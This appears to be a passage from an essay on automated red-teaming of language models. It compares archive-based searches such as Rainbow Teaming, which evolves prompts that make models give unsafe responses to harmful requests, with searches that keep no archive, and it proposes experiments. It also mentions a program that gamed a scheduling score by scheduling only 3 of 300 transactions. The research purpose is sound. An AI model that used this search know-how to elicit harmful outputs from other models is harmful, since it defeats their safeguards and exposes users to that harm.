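The researchers also ran SAGE for eight rounds on a mental-health chatbot. In each round, they tested new versions of the current prompt on users for about 48 hours and kept the best version if it increased the share who came back the next day. The measured gains compounded to 29.4%. But the highest measured gain in a round is usually partly due to luck, and after correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues put the total at 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Any search that saves prompts based on noisy scores is prone to overestimating its progress in the same way.

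Both studies measured ordinary accuracy, on which nearly every prompt scores well above zero. When a tester samples outputs to look for a rare failure, almost every prompt scores zero. A landscape that is smooth only because almost all its scores are zero cannot guide a search.

### An archive with one prompt per cell

A fuzzer's corpus preserves inputs that lead in many directions, unlike a search that keeps only its best one or two prompts. MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, is closer to a fuzzer. It divides possible solutions into a grid of categories, called the archive, and keeps the best solution found for each category.

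```
fill some cells of the archive with random solutions

repeat until time runs out:
    parent = random solution from the archive
    child  = mutate(parent)
    cell   = the cell that matches child's features
    if cell is empty or score(child) > score(occupant of cell):
        put child in cell
```

Suppose a tester wants trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, and sorts them by topic and length. The archive contains a short history question that scores 0.6. A short geography question that scores only 0.2 still gets a place if its cell is empty, and a later one that scores 0.4 would replace it. MAP-Elites thus selects questions for novelty when a cell is empty and by score when it is occupied.

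*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted this algorithm to find prompts that make language models fail. The method picks a saved prompt at random and a different cell, favoring cells whose current prompts have low scores. A language model rewrites the saved prompt to fit the chosen cell. The target model responds to the new prompt, and a judge compares this response with the response to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that produced the less safe response stays in the archive.

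Choosing the cell in advance removes the need for a classifier to sort the prompts and lets the method direct effort to neglected cells that the mutating model might otherwise never reach. But a cell then describes what the researchers asked for in the prompt rather than what the target model did. If the target gives the same refusal to prompts in 50 cells, the archive contains 50 entries for a single behavior. As substitutes for branches, the cells are manageable in number, but people invented them, and filling one may not bring the search closer to an unknown failure.

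### What reusing saved questions added

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether saved prompts help most directly with trivia questions. The target was Llama 2-chat 7B, and a larger version of the same model supplied answers for comparison. The archive sorted questions by topic, question word (such as "who" or "when") and length. One version of the search rewrote saved questions, while the other wrote every question from scratch.

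| | Rewriting saved questions | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness (higher means more successful questions) | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Share of cells filled | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Overlap in wording between questions | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Reusing saved questions helped on all three measures, and the standard errors were only about 0.01 to 0.02. But the search without saved questions already had a fitness of 0.79 out of a maximum of 1, so no method could have improved on it by more than 27%.

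The cells that stayed empty without reuse were mainly those for short questions. For length, the researchers told the mutating model only to lengthen or shorten a question, so one rewrite may not have made a new question short enough, while a saved question can get shorter over several rewrites. If this is why the cells stayed empty, the saved questions were stepping stones toward short questions rather than toward wrong answers.

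In a separate test on harmful requests, the search was less successful when every prompt was written from scratch, and also when saved prompts were rewritten only within their own cells. The second result suggests that much of the benefit came from moving prompts that worked in one category into another.

The inputs a fuzzer saves as stepping stones, by contrast, are useful even though they haven't caused any failure. A saved prompt that works for one category and needs only a change of subject to work for another is more like an input that crashes two similar programs. Samvelyan and colleagues normally discarded the roughly 24% of rewrites that were too similar to the original. Without this filter, the share of successful prompts rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. The search was apparently copying a few effective prompts into many cells.

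### Searches without an archive

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, tried MAP-Elites on newer models with a grid of 625 cells. A language model rated two features of each prompt's wording, and these ratings determined the prompt's cell. With 15,000 queries per search, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the cells on Llama-3-8B, compared with 5% for randomly sampled prompts.

The twelvefold difference can't be attributed to saving prompts alone, because the random search also lacked the archive search's mutations. Half of those mutations were designed to shift a prompt along one of the two features that defined the grid. Steering prompts this way will fill more of the grid even without an archive.

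A third method kept no such archive and instead revised each prompt up to 20 times. It filled 61% of the cells on Llama-3-8B, almost as many as the archive search, and 63% on GPT-OSS-20B, where the archive search filled only 36%. Keeping the best prompt for every cell was therefore not necessary to fill most of the grid. Saving prompts may still help, since the revision method also builds on earlier attempts. Because the cells again describe prompts, a full grid would mean that the search had tried many kinds of wording, not that it had found many kinds of behavior.

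Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analyzed 600 runs in which a language model repeatedly edited saved computer programs to raise their scores. The runs covered five tasks and three search methods. For comparison, the same model wrote up to 8,000 programs per task from scratch.

Previous studies had usually let both methods generate the same number of programs. But editing a program used nearly six times as many tokens as writing a new one, because the model first had to read the saved program and part of the archive. Prompts are usually shorter than programs, so the difference might be smaller in a search for prompts, but showing saved prompts to the mutating model always uses some tokens.

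Given equal numbers of tokens, editing saved programs beat writing new ones by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The other three all involved the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points in which the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. In those three, editing produced scores 23% to 28% higher. Oved and colleagues explain that this task allows a long series of improvements, so further edits to a good program keep raising its score.

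Comparing equal numbers of tokens instead of equal numbers of programs reduced the average advantage of editing only from 9% to 7%. On one scheduling task the advantage at first appeared much larger, but when the researchers checked the winning programs, they found that one had scored five times as high as the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. In the worst run, over a third of all candidates had this false score, because the search kept building on the programs that achieved it. Once the researchers excluded such programs, the advantage on this task was 2% to 4%.

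These percentages may understate how much saving helps a search for something rare, because they compare scores rather than numbers of tries. On a circle-packing task, the last doubling of the number of new programs didn't improve the best score, yet two of the editing methods found programs that scored 4% higher. Reaching that score by writing new programs might have taken an enormous number of further tries. The comparison also had to end when the new programs ran out, while the editing methods were still improving.

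A search can also split its budget into many short runs or a few long ones, which rely more on saved candidates. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that the best split varied with the task, the method and the total budget. On one task, the method that ranked worst in a single run ranked best when each method had 40 runs.

### Three explanations for small gains

Guiding AFL by new edges increased its coverage of GNU patch almost eightfold when the search began with a dummy text file, but by only 23% when it began with a valid list of edits. Reusing trivia questions raised fitness by 15%, though fitness and coverage aren't equivalent measures. A good starting point can make saved inputs much less important, and a tester of language models usually has one because the mutating model already writes fluent, relevant prompts.

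According to the earlier formulas, completing k steps that each succeed with probability p takes p^−k tries without saving and k/p with it. These formulas imply three ways the benefit of saving could be small.

| Situation | k | p | Tries without saving | Tries with saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy target | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Skilled mutator | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| No intermediate steps | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 million | 1 million |
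| Many hard steps, as in fuzzing | 3 | 0.01 | 1 million | 300 |

The Rainbow Teaming results are consistent with the target being easy. In the test on harmful requests, the search ran for 2,000 rounds across 100 cells, or 20 tries per cell, and about 92% of the final prompts succeeded against the most resistant models. Failures that turn up within 20 tries are much easier to find than the one-in-a-million failures for which a fuzzer needs its corpus. On trivia questions, writing every question from scratch already worked well.

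A skilled mutator could have the same effect even if the target is difficult. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about misleading questions and may be able to write one immediately, while random word changes would take many steps. Its output may also depend little on the saved prompt. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model repeatedly mutated programs for 300 steps, following one of 50 instructions. With most of the instructions, the number of different programs leveled off after 50 to 100 steps. The model returned to the same programs far more often than a traditional method that replaces random parts of a program. If a mutator produces the same few results from any starting point, it matters less which starting points the search has saved.

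A few of the 50 instructions did keep producing new programs, and similarly worded instructions could have very different results, so some of the problem may lie in the instructions rather than in language models generally. The Heilbronn results also suggest that the mutator is not the full explanation, because the same model edited the programs for all five tasks but saving helped substantially on only one. Either the model knew less about that task, or the other tasks had fewer steps worth saving.

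It's also possible that few language-model failures have true intermediate steps. Angell and colleagues found that an ordinary rewording can raise the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. If a single change can have that large an effect, a search may gain little by saving intermediate prompts. Hintze's low correlations at short distances are weak evidence for the same conclusion. For a rare failure, this would be the worst of the three situations, because the search would have to find the right prompt by luck.

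The available results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The studies of prompts mostly tested failures that were easy to find, and the best-controlled comparison involved programs rather than prompts. Easy targets are enough to explain the small gains in Rainbow Teaming, but that doesn't mean saving prompts would help with difficult targets.

### An experiment to separate them

An experiment could vary how rare the failure is and how much the mutator knows. The researchers would first choose several behaviors and estimate, from a very large sample, how often new prompts produce each one. One might appear for every tenth prompt and another for one in 100,000. They would then search for each behavior with two mutators, a language model and a simple program that replaces words with synonyms. For each combination, they would compare a search that saves prompts with one that always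 starts again from the same initial prompts. The three explanations predict different benefits from saving:

| Explanation | Common failure | Rare failure, language model as mutator | Rare failure, synonyms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier targets were too easy | small | large | large |
| The mutator already knows the field | small | small | large |
| There are few intermediate steps | small | small | small |

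All the searches should have the same number of tokens, including the mutator's. A third search should save the same number of prompts at random, to control for the effect of repeated mutation. Testing for behaviors that a program can recognize exactly, such as a response in a particular verse form, would prevent a judge's errors from determining the result.

If saving prompts doesn't help later search, the cause could also be a guidance signal that doesn't detect the intermediate steps. The researchers could check this by training a model to show a harmless behavior only when a prompt meets three separate conditions, each of which also has a small visible effect on the response. The intermediate steps are known to exist in this model, so if saving prompts still doesn't help, the signal is faulty.

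The test would take many queries, but not a prohibitive number. A day's 1.44 million queries, with one response per prompt, would include about 14 failures at a rate of one in 100,000. That is just enough to detect whether saving prompts doubles the number of failures, and a benefit as large as the one in fuzzing would be obvious, but 14 failures are far too few to detect a gain of 20%.

A smaller experiment could look for stepping stones directly. Wang and colleagues traced the saved inputs behind each of a fuzzer's crashes, and researchers could do the same for a prompt that causes a failure. They would then mutate each of the prompt's ancestors 10,000 times and count the resulting failures. The mutations have to be new, because the original chain was selected for ending in a failure. With five ancestors, this would take 50,000 queries, about 3.5% of a day's budget.

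If the counts rose from 0 to 4 to 60 along the chain, each saved prompt would have made a failure easier to reach. If they stayed at zero up to the last ancestor, the earlier prompts may have contributed nothing. But 10,000 tries will usually miss any rate well below one in 3,000, so an improvement from one in a billion to one in a million would look the same as no improvement. To detect such an improvement, the researchers would need the model's weights and one of the methods for estimating rare probabilities.
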